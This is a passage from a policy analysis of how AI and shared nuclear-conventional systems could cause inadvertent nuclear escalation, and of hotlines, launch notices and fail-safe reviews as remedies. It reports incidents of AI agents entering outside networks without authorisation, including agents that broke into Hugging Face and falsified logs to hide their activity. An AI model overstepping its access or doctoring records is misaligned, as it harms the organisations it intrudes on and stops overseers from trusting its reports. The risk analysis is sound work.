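No nuclear war has started this way, and there is some evidence that governments can tolerate attacks on shared forces. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones struck five Russian airbases and, as Shaw and colleagues note, reportedly hit nuclear-capable bombers. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Moscow had no reason to read the raid as the start of a nuclear strike. It could read an American raid on the same bases that way, which would make restraint much harder.

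Acton expects new weapons to make the problem worse on balance. Russia's early-warning satellites may have had no part in conventional war so far. But if the United States deployed conventional hypersonic gliders, those satellites would be the best existing means of detecting their launch, which would give American commanders a new reason to attack the satellites. The danger would be greater if the country under attack planned to launch on warning, because losing its sensors could make it fear losing its missiles too. This is another argument for giving up launch on warning.

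### What AI adds

AI can introduce errors on both sides of this exchange. The victim has to work out why a satellite has stopped transmitting, and would draw on conventional intelligence that AI may already have processed. Shanahan worries that such intelligence creates false confidence. If AI had wrongly flagged mobile launchers as leaving their bases that morning, the loss of the satellite would seem to confirm the error.

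An attacker's targeting software may not recognise an asset's nuclear role. It could correctly label a building as a military communications centre but miss that the building also relays nuclear orders, since governments keep such details secret and the training data would seldom include them. Software that ranks targets by how much their loss would disrupt the enemy might even rank shared centres higher, because they carry the most traffic. This is an inference from how such software would work, and there is no public case of it happening.

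Speed makes any given error rate more dangerous. Suppose one proposed target in 500 has an unnoticed nuclear role. A force that strikes 50 targets a day would hit one of these every ten days, which leaves time for the other side to complain and for someone to find out why it happened. At 1,000 targets a day, roughly the number Maven reportedly suggested on the first day of the Iran war, the force would hit two a day.

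AI also changes which parts of a network are worth attacking. Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, argues that modern warning networks have so many sensors that losing a few matters less than it used to, and that machine learning can help fill the gaps. But the data flow into a small number of processing centres that serve both conventional and nuclear users. An enemy has a strong reason to attack those centres in a conventional war, and losing them would damage nuclear warning far more than losing one satellite. Schneider considers false data more dangerous than a shutdown, because operators who don't understand how an algorithm reached its result may stop trusting everything in the system once they find one manipulated reading.

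### The joint command network

The Pentagon plans to link sensors, commanders and weapons across all the services and with allies, under a programme now called Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2). The Department of Defense's *Summary of the Joint All Domain Command and Control Strategy* commits the department to using automation and AI to "act inside an adversary's decision cycle". One of the strategy's five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command and communications with the network. The programme was still active in April 2026, according to The Watch's *Joint force, allies make progress on command and control modernization* (2026).

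Very little is public about what the integration involves, and Breaking Defense (2022) found almost nothing in the published strategy on how the department would achieve it. Commanders have said more about the principle. General John Hyten, then vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the two systems "intertwined" in an interview with Breaking Defense (2020). Admiral Charles Richard, who led STRATCOM, told senators that nuclear and conventional command had never been separate and never could be, as reported in C4ISRNET's *How JADC2 is improving nuclear command and control* (2022). Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara, a senior Air Force officer for nuclear matters, however, told an interviewer that the nuclear system was "completely separate" when he was a lieutenant, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The officers may have had different equipment in mind, but Gebara's account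 makes it harder to treat full entanglement as inevitable.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) connects the network's use of AI to interpret incoming data with its nuclear line of effort. The concern is reasonable, but the published summary doesn't establish that the same AI will process data for nuclear decisions. Integration could mean as little as sharing a radio link. The paper also reports that in 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, recommended that the Pentagon develop a framework to guide investment in CJADC2 and measure its progress. The network may therefore be less advanced than its strategy suggests, which would leave time to decide what should stay out of it.

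Designers of shared systems may also neglect nuclear needs. The Atlantic Council (2024) warned that the Pentagon's shift to large numbers of satellites may not give enough priority to the requirements of nuclear command, even as Russia and China develop better anti-satellite weapons.

### Disabling missiles before launch

"Left of launch" operations, which attack missiles before they are launched, would combine AI predictions with systems shared by nuclear and conventional forces. The documentary evidence for these operations is fairly clear. According to The New Republic, a government review some years after the 2014 memo grouped such attacks with interceptors and protective measures. Laura Grego of the Union of Concerned Scientists interpreted this as effectively a first-strike capability.

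The role of AI in left-of-launch operations, which aim to stop missiles before they are fired, is mostly inferred. The New Republic's main example is Rhombus Power, which has a $200 million Air Force contract for AI that supports strategic decisions. A trade publication reported that the company tracks North Korean missile launches for an unnamed government client. The New Republic concludes that AI may have been used in left-of-launch operations for some time, but tracking launches is also ordinary intelligence work.

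Rhombus's product reportedly made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 were accurate. That 78 per cent success rate is weak evidence of how well it predicts rare events. Suppose one in 100 movements of an enemy's launchers is preparation to fire, and software recognises 90 per cent of these but also flags 22 per cent of the harmless movements. Only about 4 per cent of its warnings would be correct. Rhombus says its product helped to prevent this kind of mistake by identifying activity at Pakistani bases that others could have misread as nuclear escalation, but no independent source has confirmed this.

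Acting on a false prediction is more dangerous when nuclear and conventional forces share systems. A missile that seems to be preparing for a conventional attack may be able to carry a nuclear warhead, and the link used to disable it may also control other nuclear forces. Even if the prediction were perfect, that wouldn't show the victim that the attacker meant to stop only one launch.

### Cyber intrusion

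A missile strike that disables a satellite leaves debris and little doubt that an attack has happened, but an intruder in a computer network may leave only a piece of code. *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (Acton, 2020) identifies three ways a government could wrongly conclude that its nuclear forces were under attack. It could mistake spying for sabotage, malware could spread by accident from a conventional network to a nuclear one, or investigators could blame the wrong country.

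Spying on computer networks is the hardest of these to deal with because both sides have defensive reasons to do it. A government in a crisis wants to know whether its rival is preparing to launch, and access to the rival's network might show that it is not. But the victim needs time to work out what any malware it finds can do, and even if the code can only copy files, the weakness that let it in could later be used for a destructive attack. The victim also knows that some of its defences have failed, whereas it would seldom know whether a spy satellite had seen through its camouflage.

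A good cyberattack might leave no trace, so a government could believe it was under attack without any evidence, even if no intrusion had occurred. Operators might blame an enemy for a fault caused by old equipment, especially if they would otherwise be held responsible. Acton adds that a government with these fears might remove the electronic locks on its weapons or pre-delegate launch authority, either of which would make unauthorised use easier.

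There is substantial evidence on the other side. Schneider reviews studies of real cyber operations, wargames and survey experiments, and reports that cyber operations have not been associated with more violent crises and sometimes seem to calm them. People in these studies also tended to be cautious about nuclear false alarms. These findings are a good reason to doubt that any intrusion into a nuclear network would lead to war. They are weaker evidence about an intrusion discovered during a war between nuclear powers, because nobody has observed one.

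Time pressure also affects attribution. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, officials discovered that someone had broken into American military networks. Richard Clarke, a White House official, recalled that they "assumed" Iraq was responsible. The intruders turned out to be teenagers in Canada, Israel and the United States.

AI agents could make such a mistake more likely. In several incidents in 2026, agents entered the computer systems of outside organisations without authorisation. There is no public evidence that any of them reached a nuclear network, and Acton was writing about human intruders, so applying his argument to agents is an inference, though a fairly natural one. If an agent run by a company in one country broke into a contractor that served another country's nuclear forces, investigators might trace the intrusion to the right country but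 wrongly conclude that its government had ordered it. That government might not even know about the intrusion, and its honest denial would sound the same as a false one. Whether anyone believed the denial would depend partly on contact between the two governments.

### Separate networks and satellites

Separating nuclear from conventional systems is the most direct way to address the escalation risk Acton describes. According to War on the Rocks, if American warning and command systems had no conventional functions, Russia or China would have little reason to attack them except to prepare for nuclear use. A threat to retaliate would then be easier to justify. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review already threatened a possible nuclear response to attacks on these systems, but Acton thinks the threat is disproportionate and that adversaries may dismiss it as a bluff.

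The main drawback is a loss of resilience. Suppose a country has 12 warning satellites, and missile defence and nuclear warning each need at least three working ones.

| Arrangement | Satellites an enemy must destroy to defeat missile defence | Effect on nuclear warning | Satellites an enemy must destroy to defeat nuclear warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 serve both missions | 10 | Lost | 10 |
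| Six for each mission | 4 | None | 4 |
| Twelve for each mission | 10 | None | 10 |

Splitting the existing fleet protects nuclear warning from a conventional attack but makes that warning much easier to blind deliberately. Separate satellites would also show the enemy which ones matter most. Doubling the fleet solves the first problem at roughly twice the cost. Schneider reaches a similar conclusion from network theory. She expects separate networks with many small centres to resist cyberattack best, but to be the least efficient and most expensive. Separate networks with only a few large centres would give an enemy the strongest incentive to strike first deliberately. She doesn't test these hypotheses against real nuclear networks.

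Separating every system therefore looks like a poor use of money. It would be better to leave most sensors shared and keep a small, dedicated set of links for nuclear orders and one warning channel that no conventional system depends on. Richard's objection that full separation is impossible doesn't rule this out. Even a dedicated network wouldn't be perfectly safe, since malware can reach computers with no outside connection.

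### Limits on data and targets

Restricting which data may cross between nuclear and conventional systems is cheaper than separating them entirely. Conventional forces need warning data from nuclear sensors, while errors and malware mostly threaten nuclear command through data coming in from conventional systems. Hardware that only lets data flow out of nuclear systems would keep warning data available to missile defence and close one route for intruders. Nuclear planners would still need some conventional intelligence, so a person could check each report and its original source before it entered the nuclear system.

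This would reduce the risk from AI errors but would not stop an enemy attacking the satellites, because the outward flow of data makes them useful in a conventional war. Some data are safest if nobody collects them. Acton notes that only the crew of an American missile submarine on patrol know where it is, so an intruder in the command network couldn't steal its position. He suggests that other countries stop tracking their own mobile launchers after dispersal.

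An attacker's targeting software could carry a list of nuclear-related assets that it must not propose as targets. The list would be only as good as the intelligence behind it, and the strike on Minab illustrates the danger of relying on old databases. An enemy that learned of the rule could protect an ordinary command post by giving it a minor nuclear role, which would increase entanglement. The list would also be extremely sensitive, because a planner could use it to choose targets for a disarming strike.

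It would be more realistic for the software to hold back strikes on any listed asset, and on any radar or communications centre whose role is uncertain, until a senior official approved them. Acton proposes a similar rule for cyber operations. The president would decide on any operation that directly affected another country's nuclear forces, and planners would have to offer at least one alternative that left those forces alone.

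Avoiding strikes on an adversary's command systems has military drawbacks. NATO has limited forces near the Baltic states and would need time to reinforce them in a war. Acton expects this would lead the United States to strike command systems deep inside Russia. Stationing more troops near the Baltic states beforehand would reduce the need for those strikes, but Moscow would see it as a provocation.

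### Promises not to attack

Governments could also promise not to attack one another's nuclear command systems. Excluding shared systems from the promise would leave out those where an attack is most likely to cause escalation, but including them would protect much of an enemy's conventional war effort. Naming the protected systems would show adversaries which ones matter most.

Acton's proposal to ban anti-satellite tests above a certain altitude avoids some of these problems. The most important warning and communications satellites are generally in very high orbits, so an altitude limit would help protect them without anyone publishing a list of them. Other countries could also observe many violations. According to Williams, 154 states backed a UN resolution against testing missiles that destroy satellites, although Russia and China opposed it. A test ban wouldn't prevent jamming or cyberattacks,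 and a country could still use an untested weapon in war.

A promise not to interfere with nuclear networks would be much harder to verify than a ban on missiles. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors under a 1987 treaty measured neutrons to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical from outside, but inspectors looking for malware would have nothing comparable to measure. Acton argues that the promise might still be enforceable, because a government that broke it would risk discovery and retaliation in kind. He cites the 2015 agreement between Presidents Obama and Xi not to steal commercial secrets by hacking, after which a US government assessment found a lower volume of Chinese activity.

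That precedent is encouraging, but commercial theft is easier to give up than intelligence about a possible nuclear attack. Enforcement also depends on knowing who broke the promise, which would be harder if AI agents sometimes entered networks without any government's knowledge. For now, Acton's more modest suggestion seems achievable. Governments would assure one another that only a head of state or government can authorise a cyber operation against nuclear systems, including shared ones. Nobody could verify the assurance, but a government that kept it would at least have to find out what its own agencies were doing.

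## Communication between adversaries in a crisis

A government that believes it is under attack can ask its adversary what is happening, if it can reach them and has some reason to believe the answer. Leaders use direct lines to explain their intentions, and military staffs use separate lines to keep their forces apart. Governments also notify other countries of missile launches and exercises before those countries' sensors detect them, and report accidents after they happen.

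Launch notices and accident reports probably do more than leaders' hotlines to limit AI errors, though they get less attention. A launch notice gives warning officers an innocent explanation for a missile plume before their software classifies it, and an accident report can correct a false conclusion. A call between leaders can do either of these things only if the leader calling already knows what happened.

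### Who can reach whom

During the Cuban missile crisis, American staff needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from Khrushchev. The United States and the Soviet Union set up the first hotline the following year. It has always carried text, which leaves time for translation and thought. Other pairs of states have since added their own links.

| Pair | Leaders | Militaries | Launches and exercises | Accidents |
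|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States–Russia | Hotline since 1963 | Several lines, including one set up in 2022 over Ukraine | Agreements of 1988 (missile launches) and 1989 (major bomber exercises) | 1971 agreement |
| United States–China | Line since 1998 | Defence telephone link since 2008 | Voluntary notice of major military activities; no launch agreement | AI-incident channel agreed in 2026 |
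| Russia–China | Line since 1998 | Defence line since 2008 | 2009 launch agreement, extended in 2020 | None known |
| Russia–Britain and Russia–France | Lines since the 1960s | Naval contacts under agreements from the 1980s | Multilateral launch notices only | Agreements of 1976 (France) and 1977 (Britain) |
| India–Pakistan | Prime ministers' line, rarely used | Weekly calls between army operations staffs | Agreements of 1991 (exercises) and 2005 (ballistic missile tests) | 2007 agreement on nuclear weapons |
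| India–China | Foreign ministers' line agreed in 2021 | Border commanders' lines | Notice of large exercises near the border | None known |
| United States–North Korea | None known | UN Command's line at Panmunjom | None | None |

Israel has no publicly known link of this kind with a nuclear-armed adversary. The table shows the links governments have agreed to, but some may be idle. In November 2024 the Kremlin's spokesman said that the secure line between the Russian and American presidents existed but was not in use.

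New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. Its expiry ended the legal duty to exchange data on missiles and bombers, report many of their movements and admit inspectors, though inspections had stopped in 2020 and most of the data exchange in 2023. The hotline and the separate agreements of 1971, 1988 and 1989 did not lapse with the treaty, so each government should still receive at least 24 hours' notice of the other's long-range missile tests. But analysts have lost an official record against which to check imagery software's output about the other side's forces.

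### A notice that stopped at the ministry

On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a research rocket from Andøya in northern Norway to study the northern lights. Russian radar crews saw a fast-climbing object that resembled a missile fired from an American submarine. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Officers worked out within minutes that the rocket was not heading for Russia, and it came down near Spitsbergen. Specialists disagree about how dangerous the episode was, and some suspect that Yeltsin exaggerated it.

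In December, Norway had told Russia about the launch, giving a window of several weeks because the scientists were waiting for the right conditions. The notice reached the Russian bureaucracy but never got to the radar crews.

Sending notices straight to the warning centre, in a format that software can compare with a radar track, would fix most of this. The comparison doesn't require AI. An attacker could also file a false notice to disguise a launch, so officers should use a notice to account for only one rocket on the announced path.

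### The missile nobody reported

On 9 March 2022, India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan. By the Pakistani military's account, its air-defence staff tracked the missile from near Sirsa in northern India until it crashed near Mian Channu about seven minutes later. The missile carried no live warhead and killed nobody.

Pakistan's military announced the crash on the evening of 10 March. India publicly acknowledged the accident on 11 March and blamed a technical malfunction during maintenance. Pakistan complained that India had not informed it immediately, and there is no public record that India used the army hotline to inform it. Bloomberg reported that Pakistan had prepared to fire a similar missile in reply but held back because its first assessment suggested that something was wrong.

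None of the agreements in the table clearly required a call. The 2005 agreement covers planned tests of ballistic missiles, but this was an unplanned launch of a cruise missile. The 2007 agreement covers accidents involving nuclear weapons. The hotline connects the two armies, but the missile belonged to the Indian air force. India has not given a full public account of the delay, but its officials presumably also had to find out what had happened and decide whether to admit it. The government later dismissed three air force officers for departing from standard procedures.

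Nuclear-accident agreements also would not clearly apply if a malfunctioning AI agent disrupted a neighbour's radar network, or if faulty targeting software sent a conventional drone across a border. The officers who first noticed the malfunction would have good career reasons to investigate quietly before telling anyone.

### Forgeries, floods and speed

A convincing imitation of a leader can do harm even without AI. During the Mumbai attacks of November 2008, someone claiming to be India's foreign minister called Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, and threatened war. Pakistani press reports said Pakistan's air force then went on high alert for about a day. AI makes this kind of hoax easier. In July 2025, the US State Department warned diplomats that someone had used an AI imitation of Secretary of State Marco Rubio's voice in messages to officials, including three foreign ministers.

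A forged broadcast can reach a leader through the news or an intelligence summary, without anyone breaking into a hotline. When India and Pakistan fought in May 2025, a fake video showed Pakistan's military spokesman admitting the loss of two jets, and some Indian news outlets repeated it. A working hotline is one remedy, because it lets one government ask the other whether a statement is genuine. Officials who expect forgeries may also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a real offer to stop fighting.

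Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, argue that synthetic media erode the shared information that crisis communication depends on. They think Cold War proxy conflicts did not grow into a great-power war partly because of bilateral contact and because decisions took hours. They also allow that better verification and AI tools for crisis management could offset some of the damage. Their assessment is qualitative and does not indicate how large either effect would be.

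A flood of false reports can overwhelm the staff who decide which reports justify a call. Suppose a crisis team can check 20 reports an hour and receives ten real ones an hour. If bots add 190 similar-looking false reports an hour and the team picks at random, it will check only about one real report an hour. A dedicated line with a few known senders is much harder to flood from outside, which is a good reason to keep it separate from ordinary email and public reporting systems.

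Speed is harder to deal with. The BrahMos crashed before anyone could have found and briefed two prime ministers, and AI agents acting inside a computer network could do their damage even faster. A call between leaders can influence what happens after such an event but can't stop it. The quickest useful message would come from a duty officer with standing permission to send something like "We have lost control of one missile, this is its path, and no other launch is planned".

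### What a signature proves

Governments can defend against forged messages with digital signatures. The sender's device holds a secret number called a private key. The receiver holds a matching public key, which officials from both sides can exchange in person before a crisis. To sign a message, the device reduces the text to a short fingerprint and combines it with the private key to produce a signature. The receiver uses the public key to check that the signature matches that exact text.

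If an intruder changes a single word, the check fails. Nobody can produce a valid signature in any practical amount of time without the private key. Adding the time and a serial number prevents an intruder from resending an old message.

A valid digital signature proves only that someone with access to the key signed the message. The leader may not have approved it, someone may have stolen the device, or the message may be false. A defence minister might sign a message stating that no missile has left the country's bases, and believe it, because a faulty AI display shows that none has. The signature would then make an honest mistake more persuasive. Launch crews have the same problem, because valid codes don't prove that the leader approved an order or that the information behind it is true.

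The message therefore needs to give the receiver details to check, rather than only an assurance that there is nothing to worry about. Radar officers could compare a missile's stated launch point, course and expected impact point with their own track within a minute or two.

### The US–China channel for AI incidents

In September 2026, the United States proposed that it and China notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). The two governments announced an agreement after a summit in Washington later that month. In the official texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), both governments promise a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a bilateral channel for incidents.

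The texts differ slightly. The White House called the subject "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, and said the next exchange would take place by November. China's State Council called it AI and said "in November". Neither quoted passage defines an incident. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that before the summit Trump had said he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", while Xi called for AI to remain under human control.

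Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models and keep human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump announced that they would establish "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would contain or when the two governments would negotiate them.

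Bessent also said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Taken literally, this goes well beyond the 2024 Biden–Xi statement, which covered only nuclear use. The Chinese account is vaguer. China's news agency, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), said only that Xi had urged the two countries to keep AI under human control. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or be monitored.

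A separate round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng had led the first round in September, and officials prepared the next one through the two countries' trade talks. This route could be a weakness in a nuclear crisis, because an alert that starts with economic officials would have to reach military warning centres within minutes. Norway's notice failed at a similar handover, even though there were weeks to complete it.

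People who follow the US-China AI talks broadly agree on what is missing. In the commentary *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), an account linked to China's state broadcaster, wants a shared definition of a major risk and rules on what to report, how quickly, and what happens if a government doesn't. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor who asks whether a stolen model or a market crash would count, and who would sit at each end. It also quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who points out that if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

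In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology-policy specialist Paul Triolo says each government must first require its companies to report serious incidents. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution adds that any incident affecting nuclear command should be reported quickly to both leaders. McGuire, one of the former officials interviewed by ChinaTalk, thinks the September agreement may be close to the most the two countries can agree on. If he is right, a short list of reportable incidents is a better aim than a general agreement on AI.

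### Talks among the five, and among three

*Technological complexity and risk reduction*, a European Leadership Network brief by Pogrebna, Paul and colleagues (2025), reports that the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) have begun discussing how to be more open about their nuclear doctrines. It recommends adding structured exchanges on risk-reduction notices and data, and putting the effects of new technologies on the agenda.

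Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, suggest that nuclear-armed states start by identifying which attributes of AI systems they find destabilising. This could be useful even if no state reveals how its own systems work. For instance, a government could say that it would treat an AI agent in its early-warning network as an attack, whatever the agent was doing there. Talks among the group of five would exclude India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, and so would leave out the pair with the most recent experience of a missile accident, India and Pakistan.

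The most prominent recent meeting, between Trump, Xi and Putin in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, involved only three of the five. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that they set no timetable. China's foreign minister said officials would continue to coordinate at working level. Xi also proposed a crisis communication mechanism among the three, according to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*.

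Kimball, of the Arms Control Association, said the meeting between Trump, Xi and Putin could at best start a process leading to sustained talks (The Brandon Sun, *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks*, 2026). He was talking about arms reductions, which China resists because its arsenal is much smaller. Crisis communication should be easier to agree on, since it doesn't require any country to give up warheads.

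### Will anyone answer?

Proposals for new communication links tend to assume that the other side will answer. After an American surveillance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan in April 2001, US officials spent hours trying to reach their Chinese counterparts. Kurt Campbell, then the White House coordinator for Asia, said in 2021 that the hotline with China had rung for hours in an empty room. After an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from US Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin.

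Crisis calls to Beijing can go unanswered for political reasons that better equipment would not fix. Chinese officers have little freedom to speak before the political leadership settles on a position, so early in a crisis there may be nobody with the authority to answer. Beijing also breaks off contact to show displeasure, as it did when it cancelled several military talks after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022. Some Chinese analysts argue that crisis lines encourage the United States to take more risks near China's coast, much as a seat belt might encourage a driver to speed.

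Other calls have worked. In October 2020 and January 2021, General Milley telephoned his Chinese counterpart because intelligence suggested China feared an American attack, and told him none was coming. On 10 May 2025, the Indian and Pakistani operations chiefs agreed by telephone to stop fighting. Their staffs were already used to talking, which may have helped, though both governments also had strong reasons to stop by then.

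None of the unanswered calls was about an incoming nuclear missile, so governments may be less likely to ignore a call about one than these cases suggest. Planning on an answer would still be reckless. Officers should treat silence as weak evidence, and a duty centre should be able to send a written message that the other side will receive even if nobody wants to talk.

### A channel can carry a lie

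In 1962 the Soviet government used Georgi Bolshakov, an intelligence officer in Washington who met regularly with Robert Kennedy, to pass on false assurances that it was not sending offensive missiles to Cuba. Bolshakov apparently didn't know they were false, so a sincere and familiar messenger did not protect against deception.

An assurance is more valuable the harder it is for a guilty government to give compared with an innocent one. Suppose an AI agent from country A breaks into country B's military network, and B thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that A ordered it. Suppose also that A would call the intrusion an accident in 90 per cent of real accidents and 60 per cent of deliberate attacks. If A says it was an accident, B's estimate should fall only to about 14 per cent.

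Suppose A also gives B information that lets B shut the agent down. A would do this in 70 per cent of accidents but only 5 per cent of attacks, because sharing the information would ruin an attack. B's estimate of the probability of an attack should then fall to about 2 per cent. Help that B can check, and that an attacker would have strong reason to withhold, is therefore much stronger evidence of an accident than verbal reassurance. Governments should decide beforehand what kind of help they would be willing to give.

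### Four proposals

The Institute for Security and Technology has proposed **CATALINK**, a crisis network that many governments could share. Each leader would have a simple device for short text messages, with openly published hardware and software that every user could inspect. The network would send encrypted messages over whichever radio, satellite or cable routes still worked. Connecting every pair of nine states directly would take 36 links, whereas CATALINK would need one shared system.

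The institute still listed the project in September 2026, when Cortino's *IST at STRATCOM* (2026) appeared on its website, but no nuclear-armed state has publicly adopted it. It would be most useful in a long conventional war that had damaged ordinary links, or between states that have no line. It would not help when a government refuses to answer, as China's defence minister did when Austin called, and a flaw in the shared design could disable every user's device at once. Governments that join should still keep their existing lines.

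Extending launch notices would be easier. The Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary 2002 agreement, already asks its members to announce ballistic missile and space launches. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and India belong to it, while China, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea don't. China did warn the United States before test-firing an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024. A standing agreement to give such warnings would reveal little, since countries normally warn ships and aircraft away from a test area anyway.

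India and Pakistan could extend their 2005 agreement on notice of ballistic missile tests to cruise missiles, though notice of planned tests would not have covered the accidental 2022 BrahMos launch. Notice systems also can't do much about weapons fired during a war. They mainly reduce the number of harmless launches that warning officers and their software have to interpret.

**A duty to report AI malfunctions** would fill the gap left in 2022. The 1971 agreement is a good model because it requires Washington and Moscow to tell each other about unexplained nuclear incidents and signs of interference with warning systems if these could create a risk of nuclear war. An AI version could cover any malfunction that moves nuclear-capable forces, fires a weapon across a border or enters another state's military network. Any of these effects would trigger the duty, so a state would not have to establish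 whether AI was the cause before sending the first message.

Governments will worry that a report could expose a weakness, but they could describe what happened and what they had done about it without revealing which input caused the software's error. A duty to report also makes a state look guilty if it stays silent, which is a more awkward problem. In the earlier example, A would stay silent in 10 per cent of accidents and 40 per cent of attacks, so silence should raise B's estimate of the probability of an attack from 20 to 50 per cent.

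But A may not know that an accident has happened. According to VOA, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 and falsified logs to hide their activity. According to OpenAI's report, the company identified its agents as the likely attackers about a week after the attack ended. If A failed to notice half of its accidents in time, B's estimate after A's silence should be about 15 per cent, not 50. The duty would therefore have to begin when a government learned of an incident, and B should be able to ask a question first. Triolo's domestic reporting rules are necessary for the same reason.

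Rehearsing crisis communication would cost the least. Operators of the US–Russian hotline have long exchanged test messages around the clock, but these test the equipment and don't measure how long either government would take to send a useful message. A joint exercise could simulate a malfunction and include a forged video, an unanswered call and a false report with a valid signature. Officials would measure the time from the malfunction until one side sent a message that the other side's officers could check.

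There is a good precedent for rivals working side by side on a software problem. In late 1999, Russian officers came to a base in Colorado to watch missile-warning data with their American counterparts, in case date errors in old computers caused a false alarm at the new year. A permanent centre in Moscow was supposed to follow, but the two governments never opened it. Reviving the idea now would be politically difficult, but each country can at least rehearse its own side of the call, starting with the junior officer who notices a problem, because the longest delay in 2022 probably came before anyone could have picked up a phone.

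## Reviews and tests before AI is admitted to nuclear systems

Governments can look for possible malfunctions before an AI system enters service. Routine certification checks whether a single component meets its specification. In a fail-safe review, independent experts examine how a whole nuclear system, including the people who operate it, could lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

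The false alarms of June 1980 illustrate the difference. NORAD's message equipment sent test messages that looked like attack reports with zeros filled in. Someone certifying the equipment would have had no reason to object, because that format was part of the specification. A reviewer who asked how a false attack report could reach the bomber force might have noticed that changing a few zeros would turn a test message into one.

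### The American reviews

Sam Nunn, then a senator, started an American fail-safe review that reported in 1992. According to NTI's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026), the committee had to judge whether the command system could both prevent unauthorised use and promptly carry out an authorised order. The government has released the report only with redactions, and most of the findings remain classified.

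Nunn later co-founded the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear risks. In March 2020 he proposed that every nuclear-armed state review its own systems, according to *Global Nuclear Fail-Safe*, a collection of documents from the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network (APLN). Congress ordered an American review in December 2021, in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2022. According to NTI's *Failsafe Factsheet* (2022), the defence secretary had to charter an independent advisory committee to examine nuclear weapons, NC3, and the systems for warning and attack assessment. The aim was to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised, inadvertent or mistaken use, including use after a false warning.

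What followed is much less clear. Su and colleagues, writing for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), refer to a review the United States conducted in 2022, but NTI was still describing the review's aims that October. The government doesn't appear to have published any findings, so outsiders can't tell whether the committee studied AI. Congress wrote the mandate almost a year before ChatGPT appeared, and the factsheet gives cyber threats as its example of a new technology.

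### NTI's case for reviews that cover AI

In September 2026, NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* called for a new generation of reviews in every country with nuclear weapons. It argues that AI can influence nuclear decisions through intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and the wider information environment, so a review of the command system alone would miss much of the risk. It also lists three assumptions behind earlier reviews that may no longer hold:

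- that systems behave largely as designed
- that human judgement remains central to decisions
- that engineers can adequately test and validate the technology

None of these assumptions was entirely safe, and the 1980 system didn't behave as designed, but engineers could reproduce that fault and replace the chip that caused it. A language model might produce a misleading summary once in 500 runs for no reason anyone could find, and there would be no part to replace. A narrow classifier that doesn't change after installation is closer to the older equipment, because it gives the same answer when engineers rerun it on the same data. NTI's argument is therefore strongest for language models and for systems that developers update often.

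Shanahan also wants a broad review that covers conventional sensors, intelligence systems, computer networks, and even seemingly unrelated uses of AI, such as the image-recognition models in the Pentagon's Project Maven. To keep the review manageable, reviewers could start with the briefings from a recent nuclear exercise, trace each claim to its origin, and examine every AI system they find along the way.

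### Four sets of proposals

Several organisations have proposed ways to examine AI before or after it enters nuclear systems. The European Leadership Network's *A Guardrails and Self-Assessment (GSA) Framework for Emerging and Disruptive Technologies (EDTs)* (2024) pairs recommendations to governments with questions for officials to answer. The Federation of American Scientists proposed a standard risk assessment for the United States in a 2025 memo, then published *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than 60 specialists. Su and colleagues made proposals for all nuclear-armed states. The European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* describes a joint project with the Arms Control Association and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab.

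| Proposal | What officials would have to do | Who could stop a tool |
|---|---|---|
| European Leadership Network | Answer open-ended questions about malfunction, hacking, automation bias, training and other risks | The government answering the questions |
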